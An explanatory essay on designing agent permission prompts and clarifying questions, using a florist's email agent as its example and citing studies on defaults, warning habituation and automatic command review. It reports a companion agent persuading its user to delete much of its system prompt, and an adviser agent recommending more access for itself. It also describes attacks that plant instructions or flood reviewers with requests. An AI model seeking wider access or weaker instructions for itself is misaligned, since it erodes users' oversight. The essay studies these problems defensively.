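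Good questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people six everyday decisions, with or without clarifying questions from an AI assistant. People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's response and accepted more responses unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement they had stated. They were more likely to accept an error in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. The florist might look least closely at the refund rule she has just discussed, so the assistant should show her what the agent would now do with the midnight message.

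### Options to choose from and drafts to correct

Several agents now have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, such as AskUserQuestion in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a version that developers can use with other companies' models. The model writes a question with two to four options and explains what each would mean, including its drawbacks. The user picks one, or several if the question allows it, or types a different answer.

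*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that first asked open questions and later switched to multiple choice. The paper reports better answers and fewer misunderstandings after the switch but gives no figures. The developers made the change partly because their software had trouble interpreting free text. Every question includes an "Other" option so that the user can go beyond the agent's suggestions.

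*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reprints instructions for a tool also called AskUserQuestion. They direct the model to put any option it recommends first and label it "(Recommended)". An option can come with a preview, which might let the florist compare two sample replies side by side. The instructions also discourage questions about choices with a conventional default. The model should instead pick the obvious option, mention it and carry on. This suits a programmer who knows the conventions, but the florist can't tell whether the model's choice is actually conventional.

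Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer because the user doesn't have to come up with the options herself, so the options need to cover what she might want. "Other" helps only if she can think of something else. She also needs an "I'm not sure" option that leads to a safe result. In the interviews by Felt and colleagues, people who read a permission aloud were completely unable to describe it 25% of the time. A florist who didn't understand the question would probably pick whatever the agent recommends, and the agent would treat her confusion as agreement.

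Correcting a draft takes a user even less effort than answering questions, and it may remind her of things she forgot to mention. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new program editor. GPT-4o then rewrote the requirements using a description of each person's background and experience. Participants generally rated the revisions as clearer and closer to what they meant. For 43% of the 130 revisions, they said the model had added something important they had left out, and for 35%, they said it had helped them understand their own requirement.

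Participants reported factual or logical errors in only seven revisions. The ten more experienced participants reported six, or 12% of the revisions they read, while the 16 less experienced participants reported one, or about 1%. Mircea and colleagues think the more experienced participants were probably better at spotting errors, though the model may have made more errors with their requirements. If experience does help people spot errors, the florist's approval of a draft is weak evidence that its technical parts are right, especially since even the less experienced participants used such editors.

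A draft can also look so finished that people don't think of changing it. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) showed ten people screens that an AI system had designed, such as an event planner, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, but several said the polished look had kept them from considering changes. One said that after seeing the design, "my thinking converged on it".

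Kim and colleagues then built a prototype that marks undecided points on the screen, for example by tinting an assumed value. Twelve people acted on 42% of the 330 marks they saw, and on 47% of those that were rough sketches. These results may not carry over to the florist, because designing a screen is less risky than giving an agent access, and eight of the twelve had formal education in design or web development. Even so, a draft setup for the florist should make its guesses equally visible. Adding "(from your calendar; is that right?)" to "Access ends on Monday 14th" invites the florist to correct the date.

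A draft therefore suits the settings that the assistant has already filled in cautiously, because an unnoticed mistake there does little harm. The assistant should ask the florist directly about the three choices that only she can make, explain the consequences of each, and use an example case to check that she understood.

### Preferences that form while she answers

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the way of asking affects the result. The florist may therefore have no existing preference for the assistant to uncover. Slovic's main evidence is an experiment with two bets, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people prefer the safer bet when choosing between the two but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. If they had a fixed ranking,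 both methods would reveal the same favourite.

Kim and colleagues saw something similar with their marks. Participants rated 169 preferences and said that 63% of them came from seeing the mark, not from something already on their mind. Prompting new ideas is one purpose of a good question, since the florist can't have a view on a choice she has never noticed. But it also means that whoever words the question influences her answer.

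Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence and didn't find it. People who had been questioned judged the test examples much the same way as people who had only written a paragraph. However, the study compared groups, so it could have missed individuals who shifted in opposite directions. The answers also didn't affect the model asking the questions, and some of the topics were ones on which people have firm opinions, such as what they like to read.

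The florist has firm opinions about her customers but probably none about email permissions. She might well say yes to "Would you like customers to get quick answers while you're away?" and no to "May software write to your customers in your name without showing you?", even though both questions describe the same setting. There may be no neutral wording that reveals what she really thinks, but the assistant can put the benefit and the risk in the same question so that she doesn't decide after hearing only one of them.

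### The pull of a recommended answer

A default can affect the outcome even more than the wording. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, 82% stayed donors when the default was to donate, and 79% chose to donate when there was no default. The "not a donor" default was therefore the one that moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen.

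*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies, in which defaults moved choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect that varied a lot between studies. Defaults had more influence when people took them as advice or as the existing state of affairs. The label "(Recommended)" openly gives advice, so it may have a similar effect even if the florist still has to click. Placing the recommended option first adds to this effect, because people slightly favour the first item on a list.

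The assistant could instead require an active choice, setting no default so that the florist has to pick. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that at first required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan, and later left them to sign up on their own. Requiring a decision raised early enrolment by 28 percentage points. Many employees apparently wanted to join but kept putting it off.

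In their model, active choice works better when people tend to procrastinate and differ widely in what they need, and a default works better when people understand little about the decision. Florists differ in how much they would let an agent say to customers, and one who puts off the settings won't come back to them, which favors active choice. But the florist also knows little about agents, which favors a default.

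A recommended default can help because the vendor has seen thousands of setups. Without advice, a florist setting up her first agent might guess, or choose full autonomy because it sounds convenient. A recommendation also saves time on choices where almost everyone wants the same thing. Few people would want an agent to delete mail permanently, for example, so asking every florist to consider it would help hardly anyone.

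However, a recommendation suits the typical user, and the florist may follow it even when it is wrong for her shop. For example, the vendor doesn't know that half of her customers are recently bereaved. A recommendation also makes her answer weaker evidence of what she wants. If 90% of florists accept whatever the screen recommends, the assistant can learn little from their acceptance about whether any of them would object to an unread reply.

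This disagreement depends largely on whether the florist knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't. She usually doesn't when the question is about a technical setting, such as which Gmail permission is narrowest, so a cautious default is reasonable. But she does know her customers, so for the three questions about them it's better to word each question so she can understand it and then require a choice. That removes much of the reason for a default. If she skips the question anyway, the agent should only write drafts, because sending messages against her wishes would harm her far more than drafting messages she would have let it send.

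If the assistant recommends an option, it should recommend the cautious one, so that people who accept it without thinking lose less.

### When the agent advises on its own settings

The florist's adviser may be the agent she is setting up, or another product of the same company. It might recommend more access and fewer approvals because they make the agent more useful to her, or because they make the product look more capable and encourage her to use it more. An agent trained to finish tasks may also favour settings that let it finish, whether or not it has anything like a wish for freedom. The company has reasons to be cautious too, since an agent that deletes a customer's mailbox brings bad publicity. The florist can't tell from the word "recommended" which of these reasons produced the recommendation.

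In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) report a case in which a user cut an agent's instructions on the agent's own advice. They interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions with abilities such as long-term memory and waking up on a schedule. One had written a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The agent told her that the prompt was "a bit too controlling", like an instruction manual. She said, "At his strong suggestion, I deleted a lot of the system prompt."

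She described this as a joint decision and kept the right to step in when the agent made errors. She had also read about how other users did things, so the agent's suggestion wasn't the only influence. Another participant didn't want her agent to have a camera, even one that stored images only on her own devices, but said that a strong request might make her consider one that didn't point at her. Feng and colleagues don't regard either outcome as harmful in itself, but they worry about what would happen if companies designed companions to make such requests more persuasive.

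Nine of the ten women regarded their agents as romantic partners, so they had reasons to accommodate an agent that don't apply to the florist. But the florist depends on her assistant to explain its setup. All ten women had spent time learning how their agents worked, even though six had no programming experience when they began. The florist hasn't, so if her assistant tells her that approving each reply is "usually unnecessary", she has little to check that against.

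A nonexpert user can't check an agent's limits by asking it. Feng and colleagues examined the code of twelve open-source projects and found that similar-looking agents enforced their limits very differently. In one, the program's code held back notifications during quiet hours. Another only instructed the model to stay silent when there was nothing to report. A third sent the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produced a specific marker for "no action". Any of these agents could tell a user that it won't disturb her at night, but only the first has code that holds messages back during set hours.

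As a safeguard, the agent can take its description of each setting from fixed text that the vendor has checked, so that it can't rephrase the description persuasively during the conversation. Hossain and colleagues follow a similar principle in their approval screen, which uses a record of the agent's actions and never the agent's own account of them. Fixed text can still reflect the vendor's interests, because the vendor writes it. An independent assistant, or a checklist from a trade association for florists, would do more to limit the vendor's influence.

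Another safeguard would set conditions only when an agent recommended more access or autonomy for itself, not less. The agent would have to name the task that needs the increase, describe the narrowest setting that would be enough, and leave the current setting in place until the florist changed it herself. The woman with the system prompt could still have shortened it, but she would first have seen which instructions were getting in the way and what each one prevented.

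### What a fair question includes

A fair question gives the florist the facts that could change her answer, including those that make the recommended option less attractive:

- what will happen to her and to other people under each option, and whether she can undo it
- what the agent still won't be able to do
- what will happen if she doesn't answer or isn't sure
- whether software enforces the limit or the agent has only received an instruction
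- who recommends an option, for what reason, and what they gain if she accepts
- how she can change her mind later

Putting all of this on the screen makes the question longer, and the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about twice as long with the fuller prompts as with the short one. Hiding the details behind a link is unlikely to work, so the most important facts have to fit in the question itself. Android's permissions came with longer explanations that users could open with a tap, but Felt and colleagues saw no participant read one.

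For the choice about unread replies, the assistant might write:

An agent that handles customer email could ask, "May the agent answer customers before you've read the reply?" and explain that a sent email can't be taken back. If the user chooses "No," the agent writes drafts and the user sends them, so customers may have to wait until the user is online. If the user chooses "Only simple questions," the agent answers questions about opening hours and delivery dates and leaves complaints and refunds for the user, but it may sometimes mistake a complaint for a simple question. If the user chooses "Yes, all replies," customers get quick answers, but a wrong price or promise may reach them before the user notices. If the user chooses "I'm not sure," the agent writes drafts only. The agent also explains that Gmail can't enforce this choice, so it depends on the agent's own settings, and that the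 user can change it from their phone.

The assistant lists the cautious option first and doesn't label any option "recommended", because the florist knows her customers better than it does. If she picks the second option, the assistant can show her the midnight refund demand and ask whether she meant for it to be held until morning.

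## What repeated asking does to attention

The question about unread replies works only if the florist reads it. If the agent asked her to approve each of 40 replies a day, she would probably soon start tapping "yes" without looking. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something a person has met many times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that the brain forms a model of a message the first time and compares later messages with it. When a new message looks the same, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the message. The comparison is unconscious, so deciding to read carefully may not prevent habituation.

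### Warnings before there were agents

In the largest early measurement, *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what people did after 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often they continued to the website anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
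| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People don't ignore every warning. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, whereas a warning about a site's identity often meant only that someone had set up a harmless site badly. Firefox also remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt consider this a possible reason why users of one browser ignored the warning more often than users of the other, along with differences in design and in which sites triggered it.

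Chrome users clicked through identity warnings for the most common error 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which were less than a third as common, the figures were 57.4% and 2.7 seconds. The difference looks like habituation, although an expired certificate may also surprise people more because the site used to work. Extra clicks did little to make people reconsider. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to get past an identity warning, 84% made the third.

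An agent's permission prompts resemble the identity warnings because they recur and mostly concern harmless actions. But browser records can't show how one person changes over time. To study that, Vance and colleagues had 102 students install and rank phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The students first passed a quiz on four permissions they must not accept, such as letting an app delete their photos. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

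The students refused 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. In a second group, whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or animation, the rate fell only to 76%. The decline may have happened because the students noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules. They knew the rules, so ignorance can't explain it.

For warnings that always looked the same, the researchers' statistical model gives roughly:

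log-odds of refusing = 2.08 − 0.027 × (warnings already seen)

The odds of refusing therefore fell by about 2.7% with each warning. Over a working week, 24 warnings would lower a typical student's chance of refusing from 89% to about 81%. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the decline. If the florist had to approve 40 replies a day, she would see 24 prompts before lunch. The formula may not hold at that pace, but fewer than five warnings a day were enough to reduce attention.

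Prompts from other software may add to the problem. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. So the florist may have gotten used to her phone's notifications long before the agent sends its first one.

### One dangerous command among many

Coding agents ask much more often than the app store did. To test how well people review the agents' requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

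The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic offers in place of prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. At least for commands like these, a tired reviewer adds very little protection beyond the check.

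The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check did equally well throughout. The decline is consistent with habituation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But habituation during the session can't explain why they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their usual work, failed to see what the command did, or assumed nothing in a test environment could hurt them.

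The last possibility matters because it has misled researchers before. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects either, so people guarding their own files might catch more than 13.6%. People also did better in experiments where reviewing was the main job. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the fullest prompts approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, and in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* people approved 40.3% to 66.8% of overreach when prompted. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% while trying to get coding work done. The florist on holiday would be closer to their situation, with the added difficulty that she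 isn't a developer.

### How people use prompts in practice

Anthropic's figures from everyday use show a similar pattern. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account, reported 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The same users reject plans much more often than single actions.

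Many users have also stopped some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs like Python to run whatever code the agent gives them, which is nearly as permissive. In all, 62% had at some point either switched the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. A vendor that relies on prompts for safety therefore has to account for the people who avoid them as well as those who click through them.

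One result of repeated asking is damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Excessive prompts and uninformative prompts probably reinforce each other, since users gain little from reading prompts they can't understand.

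Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

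This comparison is weaker than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode prevented nothing. All the accounts had also opted to let Anthropic use their data.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. It did hire outside firms for some tests, and in one of these, all 720 attempts to hijack its models with planted instructions failed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence on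 planted instructions. Anthropic has since gone further, and by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain" and notes that the AI company Perplexity also names approval fatigue as a core weakness. It adds that attackers could exploit this weakness by flooding a reviewer with requests or hiding a harmful one behind a harmless summary.

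### When a yes isn't a preference

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider a likely underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

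Most respondents (76.6%) said they still looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. But deadlines could override this caution. One interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, and those approvals would look the same in a log as careful ones.

The study warns developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, which matters for any agent that learns from past answers when to stop asking. If the florist approves ten refunds in a row while boarding a plane, the agent might conclude that she no longer wants to review refunds. The respondents were volunteers who worked in software, so their percentages may not apply to florists, but the warning holds as long as some approvals are careless.

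Anthropic's numbers suggest that a yes can reveal little about whether an action is safe. People approve about 97% of harmless actions, assuming nearly all everyday prompts are harmless, and in the trial they approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. A yes is therefore about 1.1 times as likely for a harmless action as for a dangerous one, while a no is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous action as for a harmless one. These ratios are approximate because the figures come from different people in different settings, but an agent that learns from the florist's answers should give far more weight to a refusal than to an approval.

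Careless approval can also leave a user worse off than if the agent hadn't asked. In the earlier example, asking the florist whether the agent may send replies she hasn't read was worth 32 minutes if she answered correctly. If she never refused by mistake but approved unwanted sending as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, asking would leave her about 23 minutes worse off than if the agent had only written drafts. At the 24.2% error rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, asking would still be worth about 16 minutes.

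### Questions people are willing to answer

A clarifying question takes more thought to answer than an "allow or deny" prompt, but people seem to tolerate quite a few if they can see the point. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for products online answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, and half said they would be willing to answer six to ten. They were paid crowd workers answering simple questions about a product they had just read about, so the florist's limit may be lower, especially for questions about things she has never considered.

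The quality of the questions matters as much as the number. In *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 89 people used a search engine that could show a question above the results. For someone researching the city of Bellevue in Washington, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

| What people saw | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Correct results found per minute |
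|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| A question at every search, including some good ones | 3.32 | 1.4 |
| Good questions only, otherwise none | 3.65 | 2.0 |
| Poor questions only, otherwise none | 3.00 | 1.9 |

Showing a question every time cancelled the benefit of the good ones. People were also more likely to respond to the first question than to later ones, and a poor question got more responses if a better one had come before it. A good question after a poor one undid only some of the damage. Satisfaction varied a lot within each group and there were only four search tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by some of the same researchers, also found that good questions helped, while poor and even middling ones did harm.

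This is another reason for the assistant to ask first about unread replies, which the florist will recognise as a question about her shop. If it first asks which folder should hold answered messages, she may think less about the next question. But none of these search users had to judge a risk, and a searcher who ignores a question loses at most some time.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked answers less after responding to clarifying questions. Fatigue doesn't explain this, because they answered only two questions per decision. Neither does their general trust in the assistant, which hadn't changed. Asking fewer questions would therefore prevent fatigue but not the false reassurance that clarifying questions give.

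### What an automatic check can replace

People catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and software catches 89%, so agents should stop asking and let software decide on commands like those in the trial, which were dangerous whoever the user was. The same conclusion doesn't follow for choices where the right answer depends on the user.

The difference comes from how Anthropic's check works. Edits within the user's project go ahead at once, as do actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The rest go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. It compares each action with more than twenty rules on things like destroying data or sending it outside, and checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its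 own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a programmer who says "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. This pattern suggests that software has more trouble judging consent than danger, though the sample is small and the classifier has changed since.

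The florist's request is harder still. "Answer customer email while I'm gone" could authorise the agent to send replies or only to draft them. A classifier's strictness would determine whether the replies were blocked, but not whether she wanted them sent. Since she has never said, even a more capable model could only predict her answer.

The table shows which of the florist's questions an automatic check could remove.

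| Question | Can a check replace it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent look up an order? | Yes | Her request clearly covers it, and it changes nothing |
| May it permanently delete the inbox? | Yes, by blocking it | Hardly anyone would want this |
| May it send the customer list to a stranger who asks for it? | Yes, by blocking it | The message comes from someone with no authority over the agent |
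| May it send replies she hasn't read? | No | Reasonable florists would disagree |
| May it give a courier the recipient's address? | Only after she has set a rule | The same message could be a routine delivery or a privacy breach |
| May it refund a late delivery? | Only after she has set a rule | The answer depends on her policy and the amount |
| Who handles a funeral order if she can't be reached? | No | No proposed action raises the question |

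The last row shows a limit that better classifiers wouldn't remove, because a check examines only what the agent is about to do. If a grieving customer writes and the agent does nothing, that may be its worst mistake of the week, but there is no action to examine.

People approve 97% of prompts, so removing them would lose few real decisions. That is a good argument against asking about every action, but not for full automation, because the florist may still have preferences about refunds or unread replies. A constant stream of prompts is just a poor way to learn them. An automated check also works better when it has her answers. When Anthropic tried a classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages, it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If the florist says once that deliveries may be rescheduled but refunds may not go out, software can apply that consistently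 to every message.

Automatic review also still needs people at times. Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which would leave the florist's customers waiting while she is on a plane. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The florist needs a reason to pay attention to the few approval requests that remain. Vance and colleagues' results suggest varying how the requests look, and *The Fog of Warnings* suggests making them look or work differently from ordinary notifications. For example, she could have to type the amount to approve a refund, while a plain message tells her that a reply was sent. Another "Are you sure?" would probably help less, because Firefox users readily made the third click.

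*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, and rotating reviewers between tasks before they tire. A vendor could occasionally show the florist a fake request to refund a wedding order in full, then tell her it was a test. If she approved it, the vendor could suggest holding all refunds until she is home. These tests would add prompts, so they make sense only if she gets few. Rotation is harder for someone who runs a shop alone, but the colleague who handles urgent messages could take over approvals on her travel days.

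## Asking at setup, at the plan or at each action

Writing a few standing rules before she leaves could spare the florist constant prompts that might wear out her attention, but it may also protect her less. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested such rules with people who, like her, had no professional software background. Those who wrote rules stopped less overreach than those who had to approve every action.

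### One simulated day

For the experiment, Ting Yan recruited US adults through a user-testing service in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in software, and analysed results from 113 people. Each person supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from the morning's inbox to the evening after a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride and replying to a dinner invitation. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the person's bank transactions and private messages.

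One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had already reviewed the actions. It let eight run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The third group, 35 people, set four standing rules before the day began by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran without a prompt.

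| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that people who wrote standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automatic review is less certain because it was not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The groups that blocked more overreach still let useful work through. The assistant completed 94.1% of the required actions when people approved each one and 96.9% with automatic review. The rate was also high with standing rules.

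The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the 13 seconds they saved could be due to chance. Writing the rules took about half a minute, and the florist would do that only once, so her saving should grow over a week. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them, so the florist's sense of control would be a poor guide to which arrangement protects her.

In the automatic review, the model referred ten uncertain cases to people. Blocking all ten actions would have stopped every overreach, but it would also have left the traveller without a ride to the airport. People could approve the ride, but they also let through nearly half of the overreach.

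### Why the rules protected so little

Few of the rules settled in advance whether the agent could act. People chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" in all four categories. The table tracks the group's 245 overreach actions, seven for each person.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
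|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Choosing "ask" can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who were asked to approve each action got prompts for the same seven overreach actions and allowed only 40.3% of them. The rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, and their approval rate was the highest of any group for all seven actions. If they had been as strict as the people asked about each action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the group without rules.

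Only about a quarter of the gap in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who chose "Never" for private data got no prompt about private messages, so the people who did get one were probably more relaxed about privacy. But if the "Never" and "Do it automatically" rules are counted as refusals and approvals, the rule writers still let through 60.4% of all overreach. Habituation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything.

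Writing the rules may have made people more lenient. Someone who has asked to be consulted might take the prompt as a sign that the safeguard is working, and relax. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that people checked an assistant's work less after answering its clarifying questions. Being asked for rules about spending and private data may also have made such actions seem like a normal part of the assistant's job. Both ideas are speculation, because Yan didn't ask people why they approved.

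Many people seem to have chosen "ask" because they wanted to allow some actions in a category, such as spending, but not others. Choosing "never" in all four categories would have stopped all the overreach, but also six of the 11 required actions. Before the day began, each person had judged two examples from every category, such as a small fee needed to finish a requested task and an optional extra that nobody had asked for. In 66 of the 140 pairs, the person gave different answers to the two examples, and for 53 of those pairs, the person chose an "ask" rule.

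Crude categories don't explain everything, however. Nothing in the day required access to private data, so a "Never" rule for that category would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything needed. People couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose to be asked. In 22 cases, someone had answered "never" to both examples in a category, or "automatically" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases. During the day, people also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

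Some of these approvals were probably sensible. At least 84% of the people asked in each group let the assistant phone the airport, and it is reasonable to accept an unexpected offer if you like it. It is harder to believe that letting the assistant read private messages was sensible, yet 74% of the rule writers who were asked allowed it, compared with 35% of the people who had to approve every action. But the messages and the money weren't real, so the experiment is better evidence of how the arrangements compare than of how many people would let an agent read their actual messages.

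### What the experiment can't separate

The three arrangements differed in who made the rules, when people decided, how many prompts they saw and which actions the prompts concerned. Yan's comparison of complete designs therefore can't show that writing rules caused the extra approvals. More specific rules might have done much better.

The software randomly assigned the people behind the first 100 submissions to the three groups. Yan then recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers separately, to bring the standing-rules group closer in size to the others. Without those 19, the rule writers still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people who approved everything and 19.0 points less than those with automatic review, so the result doesn't depend on the later recruits.

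But that leaves 16 rule writers, compared with 34 and 44 people in the other groups. If the software gave everyone an equal chance of being in each group, a split this uneven would be very unusual. People may have given up more often when they had to write rules first, and those who stayed may have been more easygoing than average. A larger experiment that also counted the people who dropped out could settle this.

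Even with these doubts, the result is a reason to be wary of "Ask me first", which only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle option. Yan suggests that the setup screen should show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce and estimate how many they will get. The florist might choose "ask" for refunds if that means two prompts a week, but not for replies if it means 40 a day. Yan also proposes learning narrower rules from repeated decisions. If the florist keeps approving messages to one courier, the agent could suggest a rule for that courier and continue to ask about others. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown could give her time to cancel.

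### Approving a plan

The agent could also ask after it has made a plan but before it acts. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan describes the whole job in terms the user knows, while a prompt often contains a single technical command.

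The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because a plan contains many steps and one bad step is enough to reject it. If a user objected to 3% of steps, regardless of how they were presented, and her objections were independent of each other, the chance that she would reject a plan with n steps would be:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 steps, this is 39%. A user who read plans no more carefully than prompts could therefore produce the difference that Anthropic found. Plans may also contain more to disagree with. A user might reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach or has just remembered something. Anthropic planted dangerous steps in prompts but not in plans, so nobody knows how many dangerous steps users would catch in a plan. All the figures also come from people using a coding agent.

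Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, either. Mittal and colleagues collected Reddit complaints, some of them about agents that departed from a plan the user had approved. An agent also can't plan steps it can't foresee. If the florist asks it to clear out 900 old messages, it can show her which ones it would delete, but it can't plan its answers to emails that customers haven't written yet.

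### Agreeing on a scope

For open-ended work like the inbox, the agent can propose limits instead of steps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, requires a model to work within a "scope of autonomy" that both it and the user understand. The scope defines which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including how much time, money, data and access it may use), and when it must stop for clarification or approval. The scope also needs an end time, after which the model must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. Any agent the model hands work to must respect the same limits.

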